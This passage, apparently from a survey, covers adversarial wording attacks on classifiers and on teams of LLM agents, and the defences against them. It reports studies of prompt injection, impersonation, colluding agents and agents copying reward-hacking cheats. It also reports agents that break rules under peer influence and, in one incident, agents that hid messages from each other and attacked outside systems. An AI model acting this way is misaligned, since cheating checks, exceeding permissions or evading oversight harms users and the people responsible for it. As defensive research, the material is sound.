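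An adversarial example that depends on exact wording must reach its target with that wording intact, but agents often summarise what they receive before passing it on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A carefully chosen synonym would be unlikely to survive such rewriting.

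Agents that try to pass on information accurately lose much less. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had a strong model relay briefs of twelve facts through six steps, and at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format. The instruction to be accurate probably matters, since *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that messages drift faster along a chain of agents when that instruction is missing.

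But accurate relaying doesn't help this attack much, because it preserves the facts and the attacker has changed only the wording. If an agent turns a request into a form with fields for the place and date, most of the original phrasing disappears. False information survives relaying much better. When Zeng planted a wrong name halfway through a chain of weak models, it was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

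Many systems, however, pass messages on word for word, and may have good reason to. Schroeder de Witt reports a test in which a team of agents wrote simple computer games with and without another program paraphrasing all their messages to break up any hidden codes. The agents fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts with the original messages, but in only 3 or 4 of 50 with paraphrased ones.

**A changed action.** A shift in probability that would matter to a classifier may not change what an agent does. If the scheduler's preference for the right slot falls from 95% to 80%, it will usually still book that slot. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) provides some evidence that wording affects agents' final answers. It compared paraphrases and synonym swaps with changes of layout, order or irrelevant detail, and found that the rewordings changed answers more often, by about 20 percentage points. The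 agent's first step usually stayed the same, and its reasoning diverged later. But a very small model wrote the rewordings and another small model checked them, so some may have changed the question. The tasks were also maths and factual questions, not actions with consequences.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) gives a counterexample. Rewording the requests made no clear difference to an agent that worked from the plain record of the conversation, but it misled a rule-based program that was supposed to block unwanted actions. When "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition", the program matched the request to the wrong step. In some systems, the weak point may be the ordinary software around the model.

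Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 on web research and customer service tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The newest models generally handled reworded instructions a little better, though sensitivity to rewording still varied widely between models.

A designer could also have the agent read each message several times and take the most common decision. Suppose a reworded message misleads the scheduler in 40% of readings, independently each time. The chance that at least two of three readings go wrong is

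3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

Taking the majority answer from several readings corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes an error more likely if the wording causes that error more than half the time. If a message misleads the scheduler 70% of the time, the majority of three independent readings will be wrong 78% of the time.

According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), standard agent designs include no step in which the receiver verifies what the sender meant. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools whose output a person approves, such as coding assistants, from systems whose output takes effect directly. A reworded message is more dangerous in the second kind, although even there people may notice the result. For example, a patient might call to ask why she was sent to the wrong place.

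A meaning-preserving attack leaves the correct information in the message, so checking for one can be simple. Anyone who compares the request with the booking can see that they don't match. The same comparison would miss a lie, because a booking based on a false report agrees with the report. An attacker who can write anything is therefore often better off lying. Rewording is more useful to an attacker whose claims will be checked against other records, or whose messages pass through a filter that looks for commands.

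## What experiments on groups of agents have found

Researchers have mostly attacked groups of agents by giving them false information or instructions. None of the studies covered here tested SSCAE-style text in messages between agents. Such a test would involve changing a few words of a genuine message, having people confirm that the meaning survived, and measuring whether the receiving agent acted differently. A 2025 study came nearest to this, using a similarity score to keep altered messages close to the originals.

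### Messages altered in transit

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, studied an attacker who can intercept and change messages on some of the links between agents but can't change the agents themselves. Most teams had three agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B. Some teams discussed a problem as equals, some spoke one after another in a chain, and some had a parent agent with two others under it.

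Each altered message had to stay close to the original. The cosine similarity between their subjects, predicates and objects had to average at least 0.80, and the similarity between the full messages had to be more than 0.92. Another copy of Llama 3.1 70B acted as a defender and looked for signs of tampering. It had the task and the sender's role, but not the original message.

The attack succeeded if the attacker's chosen goal appeared in the team's final output. The table gives success rates.

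| Task | Discussion among equals | Chain | Parent and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding projects | 85.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| Research projects | 88.3% | 87.8% | 93.6% |
| Short programming exercises | 71.8% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Physics questions | 80.8% | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Biology questions | 78.5% | 81.3% | 77.6% |
| Maths questions | 76.7% | 81.0% | 82.4% |

The rates were 63% to 86% when the agents ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. There are no figures for teams without an attacker, so some of these failures may be mistakes the agents would have made anyway.

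The one attack that Yan and colleagues print in full changed the meaning of the agents' messages. The agents had to find the voltage across a capacitor charged to V₀ after it was connected to two uncharged capacitors in series, where all three had capacitance C. Two equal capacitors in series act like one of C/2, so the charge spreads over C + C/2 = 3C/2 and the voltage falls to 2V₀/3. One agent explained this correctly. The attacker changed C/2 to 2C and the answer to V₀/2 in that agent's message, then made similar changes to a second agent's message in the next round. By the fourth round, two of the three agents had chosen the wrong answer.

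The altered message argues badly for a falsehood. If the two capacitors did act like 2C, the total would be 3C and the voltage would be V₀/3, not V₀/2, so a reader who checked the algebra would have found the mistake. But the message keeps most of the original's wording, and even adding "not" to a long sentence can leave a score above the limit of 0.92.

In another example from Yan and colleagues, an instruction to go ahead with a chosen model becomes a suggestion to run a further comparison first, and to prefer the simpler option if the results are close. The suggestion sounds like ordinary quality control, but a receiver that followed it would do something different. Some of the other altered messages may have kept their meaning, but the share is unknown because the study relied on the similarity scores and no people judged the messages.

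The limits hid the tampering more than they weakened it. On the multiple-choice questions, removing the first limit raised the success rate only from 80.7% to 84.5%, but lowered the score for escaping the defender's notice from 71.7% to 52.1%. The encoder check in SSCAE also had little effect on SSCAE's success against classifiers.

Yan and colleagues say that a single minor change to one message typically has little effect on a team, which is discouraging for an attacker who wants to keep the meaning. Their attack therefore spread its changes over several rounds. Under the same two limits, an attacking model without special training for this succeeded only 32% to 36% of the time.

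### One misled agent in a group

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, tested whether an attacker who knows which model runs one agent in a group, but nothing about the other agents, can change the group's decision. They used nine open models, including several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and groups of 2 to 101 agents. In the main test, two agents debated whether a request was harmful or safe. All the requests were harmful, and the attacker had added a string of characters to each one.

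The string contains no readable claim, so the right answer is still "harmful". The altered request is therefore an adversarial example in the broad sense, like the reading passages with a distracting sentence. But nobody would mistake it for normal text, and it reaches the group as part of the task, not as a message from a peer. The misled agent then sends its peers messages falsely arguing that the request is safe. Liu and colleagues note that people easily recognise these arguments as unconvincing, though other agents often accept them.

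The table shows the results when the attacker knew only that one agent ran on Qwen2, a small model. In the third column, an attack succeeded only if both agents agreed that the request was safe. In the last, any outcome other than the correct one counted as a success.

| Second agent | Agreed on "safe" without an attack | Agreed on "safe" after the attack | Any wrong outcome after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
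| Qwen2 | 0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 57.6% | 95.1% |
| Mistral | 0% | 20.1% | 50.0% |
| Guanaco | 2.5% | 15.3% | 34.7% |
| Vicuna | 2.5% | 7.6% | 21.5% |

The second agent's willingness to give way varies a great deal between the six models, although they are all of similar size. If the second agent also read the string, some of these successes may be due to transfer rather than persuasion. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the attack succeeded 89.6% of the time in a test on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

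Larger groups were harder to mislead when only one agent was targeted. Groups of more than two decide by majority, and attack success rates fell as Liu and colleagues added agents, up to one target among 100 copies of Llama 3. In some tests that kept the proportion of targeted agents the same, however, the effect grew with group size.

A model from the social sciences helps to explain both the persuasion and the effect of group size. The idw press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) describes work by Samira Abedini and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. They considered an agent that keeps arguing for one position through the ordinary channels, without taking control of the other agents or changing their instructions. It might do this, for example, because its provider wants to steer the group's decision.

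The researchers described such debates with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and were surprised at how well it fitted the exchanges between language-model agents. A common way to write it is

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion after t rounds, sᵢ is its stubbornness (the weight it gives to its own starting opinion), and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention it gives to agent j.

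Suppose an opinion of 1 is right and 0 is wrong. Two honest agents start at 1 and pay equal attention to everyone else, while an attacker stays at 0 whatever the others say. If the honest agents have stubbornness s, their opinions settle at

x = 2s / (1 + s)

With s = 0.5 they end at 0.67, still nearer to the right answer. With s = 0.2 they end at 0.33 and the attacker wins, as it does whenever s is below 1/3.

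For n honest agents, the formula becomes ns / (1 + (n − 1)s). Ten agents with the same low stubbornness (s = 0.2) end at 0.71, so the larger group resists an attacker who would defeat the smaller one. But if s is zero, every honest agent ends at 0 regardless of their number, because none of them holds on to its original answer. Real debates stop after a few rounds, which may be too soon for opinions to settle.

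Stubbornness is harmful when the starting opinion is wrong, because agents work together partly to correct one another. The press release also mentions how well connected the persistent agent is. In the formula, a well-connected attacker has a larger w in the other agents' sums and pulls those agents further towards 0.

### Commands and false reports

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, built 300 attacks on teams of four agents working in news, education, finance, healthcare and law. They ran the attacks on ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. They organised the teams in three ways: a lead agent assigned the work, the agents took turns in a fixed order, or each agent chose who went next. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten models.

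| Attack | What the altered text contained | Lead agent | Fixed turns | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A command added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | A harmful request falsely attributed to someone in authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect prompt injection | A command in a tool's output or a document | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One faulty agent | False or nonsensical messages | 44% | 47% | 47% |
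| Contradicting agents | Conflicting or misleading claims from two agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | Messages that steer the team towards a harmful action | 4% | 13% | 3% |

None of these texts kept the original meaning. The two most successful attacks also start with a command in the user's request, not with a peer message. The three attacks in which the agents were malicious were much less successful. Collusion succeeded in 0% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and the team. Its average was low partly because an attempt did not count as a success when one colluding agent carried out its harmful action and the other failed, which happened in several cases.

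Agents sometimes recognised an attack and carried it out anyway. One agent identified a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then deleted them. Safety scores also depended on the software used to run the agents. The figures in the table come from AutoGen, a program for building teams of agents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 14 to 32 out of 100 for safety in AutoGen, but 77 and 91 in CrewAI, a rival program, where it refused far more often. All ten models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

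Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) attacked a larger team of ten agents in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. One agent coordinated the work and another planned it. Four did the research, analysis and coding, two reviewed the results, and the last two wrote and checked the final answer. All ten agents used the same model, and the experiment compared teams using GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

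| What the altered text contained | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, invented citations or false claims of completion in a retrieved page | The content passed through at least two handovers without a warning | 61–72% |
| A bad plan or fake approval from the reviewers | The coordinator accepted it without checking | 79–83% |
| A false report that the task was finished or the answer certain | The team followed less than half of its plan | 81–86% |
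| Results from an impostor in another agent's place | Later agents accepted the results and passed them on | 76–78% |

Every attack therefore relied on a command or a falsehood. Bappy and colleagues call injection through retrieved pages the most effective attack. It reduced the accuracy of the final answers the most, from a normal level of 80%, but it had the lowest success rate in their figures. The success rates are hard to compare, though, because each attack had a different test of success.

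The number of tasks is also inconsistent. The averages are supposed to cover 20 tasks, with three versions of each attack, but the reported total of 1,080 attack runs matches 30 tasks (30 tasks × 3 versions × 4 attacks × 3 models).

The team seldom recovered after a successful attack. Its best recovery rate was 22%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 against impostors. With each of the three models, it recovered less than 10% of the time from injections and from false reports of completion. The two reviewing agents and the final checker evidently gave little protection, perhaps because the false content came to them from agents they trusted.

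Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the team's structure, not the model. Consistent with this, each attack's success rate differed by at most 11 percentage points between models. But they tested only one structure, so the results can't show that a different one would have done better. The choice of model also made some difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept more of its accuracy than the other two models.

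Agents can make false reports even without an attacker. Before the experiment, Bappy and colleagues examined 147 records of agents doing ordinary tasks, and 108 of the records contained errors that an attacker could imitate. In one, an agent reported results from its search agent, though it had never run a search. A team that can't catch false reports from its own members will probably also miss an attacker's.

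### A network of more than a hundred agents

The experiments described so far used small teams with one shared task. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where over 100 agents each represented a person, and some people had more than one agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. They had spent weeks posting in a public forum, sending private messages, trading goods and voting on each other's posts.

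In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a command to disclose private data about its owner's wallet and pass the same instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group received the message and followed it. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how much they could do. By then it had used more than 100 model calls, at the owners' expense.

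In the second attack, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few more to support the post. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been looking for ways to get access permissions. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

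Three fake agents with official-sounding names carried out the third attack. Each wrote to the same victim about an invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many victims checked with them and then revealed details of their private conversations. Some agents refused, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential." The attack messages combined a falsehood with a request.

In the fourth attack, an agent tricked into helping the attacker did the rewording. The researchers falsely told this agent that its job was to help a new colleague settle in and report back on the colleague's set-up. Instead of forwarding the message, the agent wrote a friendly questionnaire, and over five messages the colleague revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability arrangements. The questionnaire was more believable than the original instruction and contained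 no trace of the attacker.

This rewriting would have removed any carefully chosen synonym, but the false claim about the agent's role survived it.

These are case studies, without control groups or success rates, so they show that such attacks can work but not how often. The platform also changed during the tests. One agent's post about protecting privacy became popular, and other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before.

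### Watching teammates break a rule

Messages can also change what an agent does without giving a command or an argument. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) reports an experiment by Check Point Software Technologies in which one agent worked with ten teammates on a financial report. Laurmaa is a research engineer at Check Point, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that agents need protection.

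The agent ran on a leading model that Laurmaa doesn't name. Its instructions prohibited it from opening a certain folder, but the report required a file from that folder. To obey the rule, it had to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read updates from the ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers had written these updates in advance, and they repeated each version of the test hundreds of times.

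The researchers first had the teammates argue for breaking the rule. Without any pressure, the agent opened the folder in 33% of runs.

| What the teammates did | Share of runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 33% |
| Insisted that the ban was over and that several of them had read the file | 11% |
| Argued that delays would cost more than a quick look | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |

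All three arguments backfired. The agent told one teammate that the rule was "categorical". Arguing about the rule may have drawn attention to it.

The researchers then had teammates first say that they would obey the rule, and later report that they had reconsidered and opened the file. The teammates gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to do the same. In an early version of the test, a single reversal raised the violation rate from 33% to 48%. In the main series, the rate was 44% when no teammate reversed its decision and 98% when eight did.

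These messages don't fit the definition of a meaning-preserving attack, because the agent learned from them, in plain words, that others had broken the rule. This did not make the rule any less binding. In the more than 400 runs in which the agent broke the rule, it never mentioned its teammates as a reason, so someone reading only its explanations would have missed the influence.

The researchers adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so the rate could rise or fall. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents break rules in general. An agent that almost never broke the rule might have reacted much less. The results also come from only one model and one task.

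A much larger study, Vaid's (2026) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found the same kind of influence in several models. It reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking here means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and the messages that influenced them were simply examples of cheating in that record.

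When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained any examples. In an experiment with agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing).

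Vaid also changed only the label on a teammate's cheat, from "accepted" to "rejected". Nearly every agent copied an accepted cheat, but most also copied a rejected one. In a separate test, 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A competent reader would have taken "rejected" as a reason not to copy it. Many agents therefore reacted too little to a word that mattered, which is the opposite of the error a classifier makes when it reacts to a harmless synonym.

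In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Responses differed between models. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the tasks contained a faulty test, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified it in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Incidents with real agents

Peer messages have also played a part in security incidents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses three of them. The best documented happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had left each other hidden messages as filenames in a shared store of software packages, and they used attack methods that others had posted there.

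One agent noted that its task did not allow attacks on outside systems, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". This resembles Check Point's experiment, in which teammates' actions had more effect than their arguments. But Anderson points out that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual.

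In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated through public code repositories during cybersecurity tests, some using accounts that other agents had created. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group of human hackers used Claude to divide a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and other copies of Claude carried them out. Each message assigning a task was a command that meant what it appeared to mean, and the harm came from combining the tasks.

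None of the three accounts describes a message that misled an agent through a change of wording alone, but Anderson mentions two 2026 studies of how bad behaviour could spread between agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that pass from one agent to another, and found the risk easy to reduce at present. Weckbecker and colleagues studied a related threat that works through subliminal associations, which Anderson expects to be much harder for a filter or monitor to catch.

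## Defences for classifiers and for groups of agents

A defender can try to make the model give an altered text the same answer as the original, detect the alteration before the model acts on it, or limit the harm that a wrong answer can do. Research on classifiers has concentrated on the first two. Limiting harm matters more for agents, because a misled agent may have booked an appointment or sent an email before anyone notices.

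### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training runs an attack on a model's own training texts, adds the successful examples to the training set with their original labels, and retrains the model. Rafiei Asl and colleagues did this with examples from SSCAE.

| | Film sentences: before | Film sentences: after | SNLI: before | SNLI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 85.3% | 84.8% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
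| Attacked accuracy (SSCAE) | 15.6% | 32.4% | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Words SSCAE changed | 17.4% | 21.6% | 16.6% | 20.5% |

The training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by half a percentage point and forced the attacker to change more words. But SSCAE still misled the retrained model on 62% of the film sentences that the model had classified correctly, down from 82% before the training. The comparison may mix two models. The paper lists the retrained model as BERT-Large, but the "before" figures are identical to those it gives for standard BERT. This probably matters little, because BERT-Large was barely more resistant than standard BERT in another test.

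Adversarial examples that change the text's meaning can also harm training. If SSCAE's "Terrible location!" review enters the training set with its original positive label, the model can learn to treat "terrible" as praise.

Running an attack on thousands of training texts is slow, so some researchers add random synonym swaps instead. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, random swaps raised a small network's accuracy under a genetic attack on long film reviews from 8% to 35%. They can't do much better because a typical review has about 10³¹ permitted versions, and training covers only a few of them. Hauser and colleagues instead replaced the words that most affected the prediction, favouring the loosest synonyms. TextFooler's success rate against BERT then fell from 85% to 52% on news and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, with almost no change in accuracy on unaltered text.

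### Proving that no listed swap works

A model can resist every attack researchers try and still fail against a better one. Certified robustness is a proof that no combination of permitted substitutions changes the model's answer to a given text.

Take a toy classifier that adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. The review is "Good food", and each word has two permitted substitutes:

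| Word | Score | Substitutes and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | fine 0.8, decent 0.5 |
| food | 0 | meal 0.1, cuisine −0.2 |

The lowest possible total is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so all nine versions are positive. The lowest score for each word is enough to show this, without testing every version. The same method would work for 20 words with three options each, which give about 3.5 billion versions.

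Suppose the classifier has learned a faulty score of −0.6 for "tasty", which isn't on the list, and so labels "tasty food" negative. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the listed words, so an attacker who takes synonyms from another source can find this adversarial example.

Finding the exact worst case is much harder in a neural network. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. These bounds always contain the true values but can be too wide. For example, if one word has the vector (1, 0) and its synonym has (0, 1), the two numbers always add up to 1. The interval method only tracks that each number lies between 0 and 1, so it allows totals from 0 to 2. This excess width grows from layer to layer, so the network needs special training to keep the bounds narrow.

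With that training, the best network was provably correct on 74.2% of long film reviews, whatever combination of listed substitutes an attacker chose. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so the proven figure is close to the true one. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. Giving all synonyms the same vector is simpler but fails, because chains of near-synonyms connect words with very different meanings. In the list used here, more than 19,000 of 50,000 words would have merged into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

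These networks were much smaller than BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT, the interval bounds became too loose to use. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided the problem by treating the model as a black box. Their method classifies many copies of a text, each with random replacements from a pool of related words, and takes the most common label. Synonyms have overlapping pools, so an attacker who swaps one for another can shift the vote only so far. If an attacker can change three words, and the old and new pools share 95% of their words each time, the vote for any label moves by at most

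1 − 0.95³ = 0.14

A label with 90% of the vote would keep at least 76% and still win. If the pools shared only 80%, the label could lose up to 49 percentage points and the proof would fail.

Ye and colleagues certified BERT's predictions for 87.35% of film reviews, while TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT model's accuracy to 20.1%. They leave attacks that use words outside the synonym list to future work. SSCAE is one such attack, since it takes its candidate words from BERT's predictions. A proof about synonyms also doesn't cover inserted words or whole-passage paraphrases.

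Newer methods have the same limits. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train small networks so that their output changes slowly and smoothly as the word vectors change. They say many certified methods unrealistically assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. They report 90.7% "certified" accuracy at sorting questions into ten topics, but their table lists this as the result against one search attack, which can miss adversarial examples. The figure also counts only questions that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The network classified 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly, compared with 72.6% after ordinary training, so it would get about 57% of all questions right under attack.

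For large language models, the guarantees are still small. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied a voting method to GPT-3.5, using 1,000 reworded copies of each text. On average, the method guaranteed that the answer would stay the same with up to 1.58 words changed in sentences about films, 3.51 in news items and 1.16 in school maths problems. The SSCAE attack changed about 14% of the words in such film sentences, or nearly three words in a sentence of 20. The guarantee also applies to a shortened text, from which the method has already removed the words it classes as unimportant.

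### Spotting the altered text

Detection adds a check in front of the target model without changing the model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe one such check in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*. They hide words in a text, let a masked language model fill the blanks, and see whether the classifier's label changes. An ordinary text should keep its label more often than an adversarial one. Suppose the classifier has labelled "Spotless performance by the actor" negative. When the masked model replaces "Spotless" with "Great", the label returns to positive, which suggests that someone chose "Spotless" to mislead the classifier.

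The detector's accuracy reached 98.4% on news, 96.7% on long film reviews and 90.1% on film sentences. Short texts are probably harder because one word can decide the label. If the masked language model replaces that word with its opposite, the label of a genuine review will change.

Checking every hidden word also takes many queries. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only two. It uses a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced, hides the most suspicious words, and measures how far the classifier's confidence moves. The score is the square of that change, so if confidence in "negative" falls from 0.97 to 0.30, the score is 0.45, and if it falls only to 0.93, the score is 0.0016. The method requires no examples of attacks, but it does need the classifier's confidence score. It also looks for individual words that don't belong, and a fluent paraphrase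 may not contain any.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than in these tests, because most real messages are normal. If a detector misclassifies 3.3% of both normal and altered texts, and 10 of 10,000 messages are altered, it will catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 330 normal ones.

### Rewording the input before the model reads it

An adversarial example often depends on particular words, so a defender can reword every input. Hauser and colleagues made eight copies of each text, randomly replaced 40% of the main words in each copy, and added up BERT's scores. Combined with their training on synonym swaps, this cut TextFooler's success rate to about 4% on both news and Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than one point. Without the training, rewording still cut the success rate to 10% on news, but accuracy dropped from 94.6% to 87.9% because BERT hadn't been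 trained on such clumsy text.

The defence runs the model eight times for each text. In the test, it apparently reworded adversarial examples that were already finished, so an attacker who could query the defended system might do better. Hauser and colleagues also set the defence's limit on word similarity to match the attack's, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Rewording is riskier between agents, where exact details matter. In the test Schroeder de Witt reports, agents writing computer games succeeded far less often when a program paraphrased their messages.

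### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets an agent detect whether a message from another agent was changed along the way. The sender computes a code from the exact text and a secret key. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one letter has changed. Each message can also carry a record of its origin, such as the agent that wrote it and the document it relied on.

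Suppose the agent that reads patients' letters signs the requests it sends to the appointment scheduler. If an attacker intercepts a request and changes "clinic" to "hospital", the scheduler will reject it, even if the two words mean the same thing in that request. Signatures would therefore have stopped the attack by Yan and colleagues, which relied on altering messages in transit.

But suppose the patient chose the word "hospital" in the letter because it tends to trigger an emergency booking. The first agent copies the sentence into its request and signs it. The valid signature proves that the request came from that agent and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the wording still misleads the scheduler. The record of origin is more useful here, because it can show the scheduler that the sentence came from a patient.

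### Four defences for six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026), Paul and Nandy tested signatures along with three other defences. In their system, one agent coordinated five others that retrieved financial documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of prompt injection, with 50 texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its role.

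The other defences work as follows:

- Cleaning at boundaries checks every message that enters or leaves an agent. It enforces a fixed format and a maximum length, and a small classifier looks for text that gives orders.
- Narrow permissions limit each agent to the tools its role requires. The retrieval agent can search documents but can't run code, whatever a message tells it to do.
- Traffic monitoring flags unusual recipients, volumes, content or sequences of messages.

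The table gives attack success rates. The agents' written instructions already told them to reject unauthorised requests.

| Defence | User's input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Attacks on the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and origin records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Cleaning at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
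| Narrow permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The last row averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types, so one of the figures must be wrong, but the reduction is large either way.

Signing messages between agents has a surprisingly strong effect. In one of these attacks, an agent that has already been misled puts an instruction in its own reply, which would carry a valid signature. The record of origin may have exposed the instruction, but Paul and Nandy don't separate the effects of the record and the signature.

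The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task that normally took 4.8 seconds. The cleaning classifier also wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message, and the errors are independent, a task with 15 messages has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

These results cover only a fixed set of attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models. The attack texts were refined to get past the written instructions, not the new defences. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time.

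### Tracking where information came from

Permissions apply to one agent at a time, but several permitted steps can together cause harm. For example, one agent may read a password file, another summarise it and a third email the summary. Information-flow rules attach a label to sensitive or untrusted content, keep it attached as agents pass the content on, and block certain combinations of source and action.

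*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions, such as sending external emails, until a program has checked the whole path. Across four sets of tests, the average attack success rate fell from 69.3% to 12.7%. It rose to between 19% and 32% when the researchers wrapped the harmful requests in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from about 95% to 91%. On harmful tasks, the defence added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds.

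The rules are fixed, but a language model helps assign the labels, so an attacker could look for wording that makes the model miss one. Such wording would be an adversarial example against the defence. The defence also depends on labels surviving when an agent summarises or rephrases the content, which *APEX* (2026) identifies as a weakness.

Stricter systems leave fewer decisions to the model. CaMeL, from 2025, separates the user's request from untrusted content and uses a program to restrict what each piece of data may be used for. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that CaMeL stopped every attack on some models but reduced the share of tasks completed by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), simplified versions of two such systems cut GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 54% to 31.5% with one and 17% with the other. Training a model to ignore injected commands worked better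 in that study, reducing attack success by 55% for the smaller version of the model and 74% for the larger one.

Better models may not remove the need for such controls. *CapLite* (2026) compared defences on 15 models and found that unprotected agents followed injected instructions more often as the models became more capable. No attack succeeded against its own system, which enforces permissions in code.

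### Messages that contain no command

There are no figures for how well these agent defences handle peer messages reworded by SSCAE or a similar attack, so their value against such text has to be judged from how they work. Training a model to ignore injected commands, or using a classifier to detect them, probably helps little because a reworded appointment request contains no such commands. The message's sender, recipient and length would also be normal, so traffic monitoring would be unlikely to flag it.

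*APEX* describes a defence that runs the agent a second time on the same outside content, but with a neutral task. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the content must have caused it. This can catch a letter that orders the scheduler to put one patient first, but it would miss one whose wording only affects how the scheduler carries out a genuine request.

Fixed formats are more promising because a form with fields for the place, date and urgency level keeps little of the patient's wording. The agent that fills in the form still reads the letter and could choose the wrong urgency level, but it can make fewer kinds of mistake. However, the form leaves out details, such as a remark that the patient can't climb stairs.

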